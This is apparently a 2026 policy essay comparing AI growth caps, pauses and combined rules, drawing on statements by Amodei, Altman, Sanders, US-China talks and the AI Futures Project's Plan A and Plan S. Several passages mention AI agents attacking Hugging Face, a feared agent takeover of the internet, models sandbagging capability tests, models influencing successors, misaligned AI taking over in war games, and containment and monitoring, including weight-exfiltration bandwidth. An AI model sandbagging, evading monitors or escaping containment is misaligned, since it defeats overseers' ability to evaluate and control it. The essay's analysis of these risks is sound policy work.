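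The signatories wanted government help because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would do better if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do.

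Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

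Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. The word "unchecked" leaves room for fast progress that evaluators have examined, which a growth cap would forbid.

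In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe ones. This was already stricter than his position earlier in the year. He thought even stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to look more like nuclear material, but advised against adopting them before the evidence supported them.

Other company heads replied to the September essay within hours. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Neither mentioned a rate. Three days earlier, OpenAI had set out its own position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which calls for mandatory national regulation and for international standards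 on "when and how development should slow or stop". That is closer to a conditional pause than to a cap, because the decision to slow down would depend on safety.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, raised a different concern in November. According to VOA, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, and wanted researchers to leave the "default path". Reaching the same superintelligence more slowly would not remove that concern.

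### Fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced two voluntary delays at Anthropic. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* notes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require, and attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors.

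*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead. A company acting alone therefore can't slow down for long without falling behind, which is the best argument for a law that binds its competitors too. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman also arguing, on the same day, that shared standards are essential to keep more cautious developers from being at a competitive disadvantage.

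Supporters of a halt were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. For the sake of argument, he assumes the dangerous phase of recursive self-improvement would last six generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Six waits of the legal minimum length Amodei proposes would add between a year and a year and a half, a serious delay if each generation would otherwise take only weeks.

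Outsiders also can't confirm that Anthropic slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic's share prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Its shares rose on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

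Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, might oppose a pause even if everyone took part. A treaty with reliable inspections would address his objection that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also opposes a pause because he expects great benefits from AI and believes developers can make it safe. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and presumes that he wouldn't. If so, better verification would make a pause more feasible but wouldn't win Amodei's support.

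### Congress after the midterms

The best-known political campaign is for a halt. Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced their bill in September with endorsements from employees of AI companies. One endorser, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded to Wang's essay by calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying "it can't wait until 2027". The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence had over 50,000 signatories when AI Safety Newsletter reported on it.

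In September, the Associated Press reported that the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its chances improved in November, when Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. They take control on 3 January 2027. The bill was still in committee, and bills lapse when a Congress ends, but Sanders intends to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. In a Senate speech on 2 December, he called AI a national emergency and repeated his demand for a pause and a ban.

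A majority doesn't give Democrats enough votes to pass the bill. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) explains that most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. President Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

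Some Republicans might join them. Sanders appeared at an AI conference in September alongside Republicans including former White House adviser Steve Bannon. But many Democrats may not make AI their first concern. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes a plan for the party's first 100 days that focuses on living costs and oversight of the administration, with early votes on health care.

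Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred term for AI, though he has also said that "we have to be careful". His administration has sometimes held models back. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. So the administration will restrict particular models on security grounds but rejects general limits, which would include even a generous growth cap.

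Sanders, Casar and Ansari want a halt, and Amodei wants waiting periods and tests. A cap on yearly growth might be a compromise between these positions, but legislators could also compromise by shortening the halt or weakening the tests.

### The talks with China

A treaty for either design would need to include China. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the agreement Amodei has in mind. Both countries would test models before release, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and ban certain dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons. Meanwhile, the United States would restrict China's access to chips and stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

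The U.S. and Chinese governments have discussed parts of this. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. VOA (2026) reports that before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work on ways to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced models.

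The main result Bessent reported from Shenzhen was an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Neither outlet reports any commitment to slow development. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November, four days before he spoke publicly about the agreement, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

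Asked in November about an American-led agreement to protect AI supply chains, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. She was not talking about the pace of development, but her objection suggests how China might respond to a plan that limits its chips while asking it to slow down.

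The talks on incidents and testing could still help. Under either design, inspectors from the two countries would need agreed tests and a way to report violations. Officials who have used a hotline for smaller problems may also trust it more in a crisis. The talks would leave open whether development should slow by a fixed rate, stop until researchers meet a condition, or continue at full speed.

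### What voters have said

In his December speech Sanders cited polls showing that 70 per cent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and 81 per cent think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* gives no question wording, date or sample size for either. The wording could matter, because someone may want more regulation of chatbots for children without wanting any limit on frontier training.

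Sanders also said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to stop or limit the construction of data centres. Votes are better evidence than polls, but opponents of data centres probably push for a vote where they expect to win. People may also have local reasons for opposing a large building that uses a lot of power. Amodei considers the hostility to data centres mostly an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. If he is right, it could turn into support for a slowdown, or equally into support for job guarantees or higher taxes on AI companies.

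These figures can't show which design voters prefer. Most people could approve of a slowdown in one poll and a pause in another because many of them support both. To find out which they prefer, pollsters would have to offer a slowdown, a pause and no limit in the same question, and describe the drawbacks of each limit. For example, they could describe a slowdown as slower improvement every year, and a pause as no new frontier models until independent scientists agree they are safe. The November exit poll measured how much voters cared about AI and data centres, not which rule they wanted.

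### Who gains and who loses?

Some critics think AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays this argument from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who says incumbents would shut out newcomers through rules that only companies with large legal teams can afford to follow. Lehane's answer is to regulate only the handful of companies at the frontier. That would protect small companies as long as they stayed small, but a newcomer approaching the frontier would still face costs that the incumbents could more easily afford.

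The way a growth cap is written determines whether it protects the leading companies. Suppose the leader uses 100 units of training compute, a latecomer uses 20, and each could increase its compute fivefold a year without a rule. The table compares a single ceiling for all companies, a limit that lets each company grow by 58 per cent a year from its own starting point, and a pause that lets latecomers grow until they reach the leader's level.

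| Years after the start | Single rising ceiling: leader / latecomer | Same growth rate for each: leader / latecomer | Pause at the leader's level: leader / latecomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 20 |
| 1 | 158 / 100 | 158 / 32 | 100 / 100 |
| 2 | 251 / 251 | 251 / 50 | 100 / 100 |

Under a common ceiling, the latecomer catches up with the leader in less than a year and a half. If each company has to grow at the same rate from its own base, the leader stays five times as large. Leading companies would therefore prefer individual limits, while latecomers would prefer a common ceiling. The United States and China would have the same conflict. A common ceiling would let China catch up if it could get enough chips, while equal percentage growth would preserve America's advantage.

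A pause set well below the frontier, as in the Sanders-Casar bill, would also protect incumbents from new competitors, because companies could apparently keep selling released models while nobody trained rival ones. But investors who had paid for a long period of growth would still lose heavily, and that loss seems a better guide to how the companies would lobby than the protection from competition.

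Chip makers would probably prefer a cap to a pause, because their customers could keep buying hardware both for larger training runs and for running models. A pause on training would remove the demand for training hardware but leave the demand for hardware to run models, unless governments also limited the number of chips. Amazon, for instance, announced an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December, alongside a chip for AI work, and customers can run the model on their own hardware or through Amazon's cloud service. A company that earns its money from running models has less to lose from a halt to frontier training than one whose value depends on its next model.

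Workers whose jobs AI could replace might have more time to retrain or find other work under either rule, though companies could still automate jobs with existing models during a pause. Amodei would rather slow job losses directly, with tax incentives for companies that keep their staff and insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work.

Patients could lose from either rule. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose better AI would lead to a particular cure in six years. A three-year pause followed by progress at the old speed would delay the cure to year nine, and so would a cap that slowed progress by a third throughout. The political effect would differ, because patients could blame a pause for visibly stopping development, while few people would notice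 that a cap had slowed it. People with incurable diseases would also know that a pause affected them, and they could lobby to end it with more public sympathy than an AI company would get. Exemptions for medical research would reduce this pressure if narrow models could do most of that research.

If either rule became law, the obstacles to passing it would help protect it. Opponents would need 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign to repeal it, so a cap or a pause could outlast the majority that passed it. They could more easily weaken it by cutting the regulator's budget or appointing someone who disliked the rule. A lenient official could end a pause, but everyone would see frontier training resume. Under a cap, the same official could loosen the limit by changing how developers count their compute, which would draw little public attention.

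## Can one rule combine a growth rate with a safety condition?

Legislators could write a law that contains both a growth cap and a conditional pause. In the simplest version, developers stop at a given level until researchers understand the models at that level. The limit then rises by one step, and developers stop again when they reach it.

In the notation used earlier for a cap and a pause, the limit under a staircase is

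L(t) = L₀ × sⁿ

where s is the size of each step and n is the number of times researchers have met the release condition by year t. Under a growth cap, the exponent is simply the number of years, but nobody can calculate n in advance. A single pause amounts to a staircase with one step of unlimited height.

The average pace depends on how long researchers spend on each level. With tenfold steps and five years per level, the limit grows by an average of 58 per cent a year, the same as under the 0.2 target. At two years per level, it grows by half an order of magnitude a year, which was the actual pace in early 2023. A staircase may therefore hardly slow developers if the test is easy. A law could guard against this by also setting a growth cap and applying whichever limit is lower.

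In the invented example below, the limit starts at 100 units and each step raises it tenfold. Researchers meet the condition after two years and again after three, then get stuck.

| Years after the start | Growth cap, 58% a year | Single pause | Staircase | Lower of cap and staircase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 158 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 251 | no limit | 1,000 | 251 |
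| 3 | 398 | no limit | 10,000 | 398 |
| 10 | 10,000 | no limit | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 15 | 100,000 | no limit | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The combined rule restrains developers through the growth cap while alignment research goes well and through the safety test once research stalls. Its limit is never higher than the one the cap or the test would set alone, so it also gives up the most benefit from AI if the danger turns out to be small.

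A rule that requires approval before each step must also set the size of the steps. A thousandfold rise takes three tenfold steps or about ten doublings. If each approval has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, whatever the size of the step, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 6 per cent with three steps and 18 per cent with ten. To reduce the 18 per cent to 6, evaluators would have to cut their error rate on each doubling to about 0.6 per cent. That is plausible, since they would be judging each new model from a model half as powerful instead of a tenth as powerful. A mistake would probably also do less harm after a small step.

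If the steps were measured in raw training compute, developers could use better algorithms to make their systems more capable without passing any test. The main proposals of 2026 therefore limit capability, risk or the compute that companies use for research.

### Plan A: a ceiling that two countries raise together

AI 2040: Plan A, which the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, combines a moving ceiling, a growth limit and a long halt. In the scenario, an American president proposes joint regulation to China in the late 2020s, after a series of alarming models, and China accepts. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese leaders share many of the American worries, and a rule that kept the two countries level would suit them because China is behind.

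In the scenario, a deal between America and China takes effect in 2029, and both countries stop training new models for about six months while they set up inspections. Each country still regulates its own companies but can see what the other country's companies are doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that officials then argue, bargain and threaten over anything that alarms them. He now wishes the scenario had America regulate its own companies first. He thinks China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already made some sacrifices, and that a breakthrough during long negotiations could start the race the deal was meant to prevent.

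In the scenario, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba resume training after the first halt under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate and time. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls this a capabilities schedule. The two governments would decide which capabilities are too dangerous, when a gain is worth some risk, and whether to allow particular algorithms, so the rate is a political judgement that officials can revise as evidence comes in. Under the scenario's schedule, AI that could have matched top human experts in 2030 does so in the mid-2030s.

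Companies would publish nearly all their research, though not the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so outsiders could check these judgements. Experts with no tie to a company could then criticise a weak safety case, and a company would gain little by finding a better algorithm first. But hidden projects could read the research too. The authors estimate very roughly that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, 47 per cent if auditors released only redacted reports, and 14 per cent if researchers could not leave the site. They still prefer full publication because they fear bad regulation more than hidden projects. Kokotajlo suspects that full publication is the part of the plan governments are least likely to adopt.

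By 2032 or 2033, economic output is growing by about 85 per cent a year, because AI systems and robots form a workforce that can double once or twice a year. Governments find such growth destabilising and limit it with tradable permits for robots and compute. Kokotajlo describes the result as about one doubling a year. The plan, as quoted in the LessWrong review *Plan A by AI 2040*, caps the production of robots and compute at "'only' 4x annual growth", which is two doublings. The figures are compatible if Kokotajlo means the whole economy, parts of which grow more slowly than robots and compute.

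A fourfold limit allows 0.6 orders of magnitude of growth a year, three times the 0.2 target. That is loose for a growth cap, but the limit is meant to restrict the number of AI systems and robots. The ceiling covers what they can do.

Permits would also give voters a stake in the rule, because the government would pay the revenue out to citizens. The American limit for 2032 is 80 million robots. At the plan's price of about $200,000 each, permits for all of them would be worth $16 trillion, or roughly $47,000 per American. A cap on training runs offers voters nothing comparable. The reviewer expects permits to cost more, and thinks this would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

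### The halt at expert level

The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top experts at almost every task. The authors think people could still contain such a model even if it were not fully aligned. Companies would keep models in guarded data centres, limit how fast data can leave, and have AI systems from rival companies and countries monitor the models.

The transparency plan allows about one megabyte a second, or 32 terabytes a year. At that speed, someone could steal a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in 12 days if nobody noticed. Astral Codex Ten estimates that theft would take decades, but this holds only for models of several hundred terabytes. The plan would also put all outgoing data into a public record, which should make theft easier to spot.

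To go further, researchers would have to solve alignment with the help of perhaps billions of these expert-level systems. In the best case, they would replace today's kind of AI with one whose good behaviour they could prove. By about 2040 in the scenario, governments are confident enough to give aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people keep making policy. Superintelligence requires even stronger evidence. Astral Codex Ten argues that if the AI researchers said they needed until 2100, people should wait.

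This condition for ending the halt is scientific and has no numerical threshold. The authors would let the halt continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but they want to finish within a decade or two because they expect the treaty to break down eventually. If research had stalled by 2045, officials would have to choose between lifting the halt before the condition was met and relying on a weakening treaty.

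Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy expert-level systems, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could do it in a few years. That requires the systems to be honest before anyone has solved alignment, so researchers would first have to use them for work whose results people can check.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does. His team has also run about ten games that begin after America and China have agreed in principle to the plan, with players representing governments, companies and AI systems. On average, these went much better than games that began with a race.

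In roughly two of the ten games, however, the players restricted compute for AI development without finding out how companies used it. Few researchers could work with the models, so after several years they had learned little about alignment. A new administration then lifted the limit, and misaligned AI took over. A handful of games run by the people who wrote the plan is weak evidence, but the sequence is plausible, because a limit on compute can delay development without giving researchers the access to models they need to study alignment.

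### Plan S: stop first

The authors also sketch Plan S, a shutdown of unspecified length. People could keep using existing models, but every major country would ban AI research, which would become as taboo as human cloning. Progress would be at least ten times slower. In the versions the authors prefer, frontier development stops for several years while the world plans how to proceed safely, and then resumes.

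*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the treaty would probably fail before that planning pays off, and that even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". Astral Codex Ten cites the START nuclear treaties between America and Russia, which lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms are another reason for haste, because once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors could no longer be sure that nobody was doing it.

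If governments feared that a hidden project was gaining on them, they could speed up a little under Plan A but would have to end the shutdown under Plan S. Kokotajlo adds that people would give up many benefits under Plan S, though fewer than they might think. Even if AI stopped improving today, he expects businesses to spend the next 20 years finding uses for existing models, with effects comparable to those of the internet.

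Supporters of a shutdown question whether it would soon collapse. The whaling moratorium has outlasted the START arms treaty, but no country needs whales for its security, so the history of treaties doesn't settle this. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he were convinced that agreements could hold for decades. The authors say the test is whether the deal is stable and whether training stronger models early in it would help safety more than it added risk.

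A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that regulating AI research while letting it continue would hardly reduce the danger. The commenter put the chance of extinction or a lasting loss of human control at 98 per cent if the leading companies kept advancing as they have. One of the authors replied that Plan S was a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

Another critic would use the extra decades to increase human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. The author replied that smarter people might race faster, and that raising the whole world's intelligence as far as the critic wanted would almost certainly take more than 30 years. The better choice depends on how hard alignment is. If today's researchers could solve it within ten years, waiting for smarter ones would waste time, but if they are nowhere near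 a solution, a ten-year plan ends too early.

The LessWrong reviewer questions whether Plan S is practical. A tenfold slowdown would probably need intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance, because the line between legal and forbidden research would be fuzzy. There may be only a short period when AI is good enough to enforce the ban but not yet too dangerous for the ban to help.

### Four options for American companies

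America could start without China. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested four ways to slow American companies, beginning with the easiest.

| Option | What companies would have to do | What would let capability rise faster |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | Use all their compute to serve customers | The government has a better rule ready |
| Compute shares | Use at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | A regulator lowers the minimum shares |
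| Nine-month rule | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Newer models reach nine months |
| Risk limit | Keep the assessed risk of catastrophe below a maximum | Better safeguards reduce the assessed risk |

The government could order the halt almost immediately. It would then replace the halt with either the compute shares or the nine-month rule, and move to the risk limit once it had competent assessors. Only the risk limit depends directly on safety. A regulator could adjust the compute shares in response to evidence, though the project would base the adjustments on measured capability.

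Companies would look for ways around the shares. A customer could use a company's model to produce training data and sell the data back, so the project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do. Auditors with the same access as employees would check that the compute really served customers. A company might also train a model to do badly on capability tests. According to the project, auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks.

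The project modelled shares of 70 and 25 per cent, starting when AI can fully automate software engineering, with the remaining 5 per cent going to capability research. It assumed that safety research helps capability as much as another 5 per cent would, so companies keep the equivalent of 10 per cent for capability research. The shares cause most of their delay while AI is relatively weak, whereas the nine-month rule allows faster progress at that stage and slower progress later. These results depend on the authors' median guesses about how quickly AI would improve without a rule.

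A rough calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose a company had been using half its compute for capability research. That share would fall to the equivalent of 10 per cent. By Plan A's rule of thumb that ten times the compute gives five times the speed, its research would go about a third as fast. In the project's example, going from fully automated coding to AI that dominates top experts takes 18 months at full speed, so it would now take about four and a half years. But the project thinks America can delay by only about a year before China catches up. The company would use up that year in the first 18 months, when it was only a third of the way there.

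The nine-month rule works like a growth cap whose rate depends on how fast developers were progressing nine months earlier. Customers would also usually get a new model before the company could use it to build a successor, so the public would have some warning. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate sharply might accept the rule because, if they are right, it would have little downside.

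A risk limit would let companies build stronger models whenever they had good evidence of safety. It would also give them a reason to withdraw a model caught trying to influence its successor, or to agree with competitors on safer algorithms that needed ten times the compute. But a company that must keep next month's risk low gains little from research that may take five years. The project admits this weakness, which is a reason to require some safety research as well.

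A separate proposal would combine a hard cap on the compute each company uses for research with a progressive tax below the cap. A limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder. The cap is meant for dangers that could arise suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax for harms that grow gradually. Another tax, on the use of highly capable models, would slow job losses. The proposal's author isn't sure that a slowdown will ever be desirable but wants regulators to be able to adjust these limits and taxes if it is.

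Suppose the cap is 100 units of compute, the first 50 are untaxed, the tax on the next 25 equals their cost, and the tax on the last 25 is three times their cost. A company that used all 100 would pay as much in tax as it paid for the compute. It would probably drop its least promising experiments first, which a regulator could not identify. But nobody knows how much a given tax would slow research, and a company that expected to win an enormous market might pay almost any tax, though the cap would still limit it to 100 units.

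A limit on research compute, unlike a cap on training runs, would slow the discovery of algorithms as well as their use. It would have the same accounting problem as the compute shares, because companies could describe research as service to customers.

### Do companies keep promises to stop?

OpenAI prefers a safety condition to a fixed growth rate. It wants governments to set shared safety standards. Lehane, its head of global affairs, thinks that if companies can't meet a standard without slowing capability growth, the standard should take priority. He didn't specify any standards or give any numbers.

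In November, Altman and Brockman proposed a series of capability limits. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient, so the limit they faced would rise as safety methods improved.

OpenAI already has a version of this internally. Lehane says that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it more widely, and that OpenAI's framework requires it to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra and the 11-day training pause suggest that OpenAI can follow such rules for weeks, but neither shows that it would stop for a year while a competitor overtook it.

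In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a promise of this kind because of competition. It removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change made Anthropic's pause depend on its rivals as well as on its safeguards. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the exception could apply most of the time. It would be most likely to apply in a close race, when companies have the strongest incentive to take risks. If every developer adopted the same exception, none would have to stop unless it was far ahead.

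A voluntary growth cap would come under the same pressure. A company that let its training runs grow by 58 per cent a year while its competitors' grew fivefold a year would fall behind by a factor of more than 30 in three years. A law could remove this pressure within one country, but countries would still compete with each other.

### Disputes over the rate and the test

A combined rule would stop the limit from rising if researchers found deception they couldn't explain, whereas a cap alone would let it keep rising. It would also settle in advance what developers may do after a pause ends. But negotiators would have to agree on both a rate and a test, and whoever lost the argument over one could reopen the other. For example, a company that failed to get the rate raised from 0.2 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year could lobby for a weaker safety case instead.

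Plan A's robot permits show how hard it would be to agree on the rate alone. The LessWrong reviewer sees no natural compromise between America and China. Limits based on population would reduce China's lead in robots, while America would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had. American politicians might also disagree with each other, with Democrats wanting a strict limit to protect jobs and Republicans a looser one to create wealth. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

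Kokotajlo worries more about the test. He thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, especially in the early years, when they have little experience. His next concern is that the countries quarrel and the agreement breaks down. A slower rate would give regulators more time for each decision and reduce the damage from any one mistake, but it would also give a country that felt held back more reason to leave.
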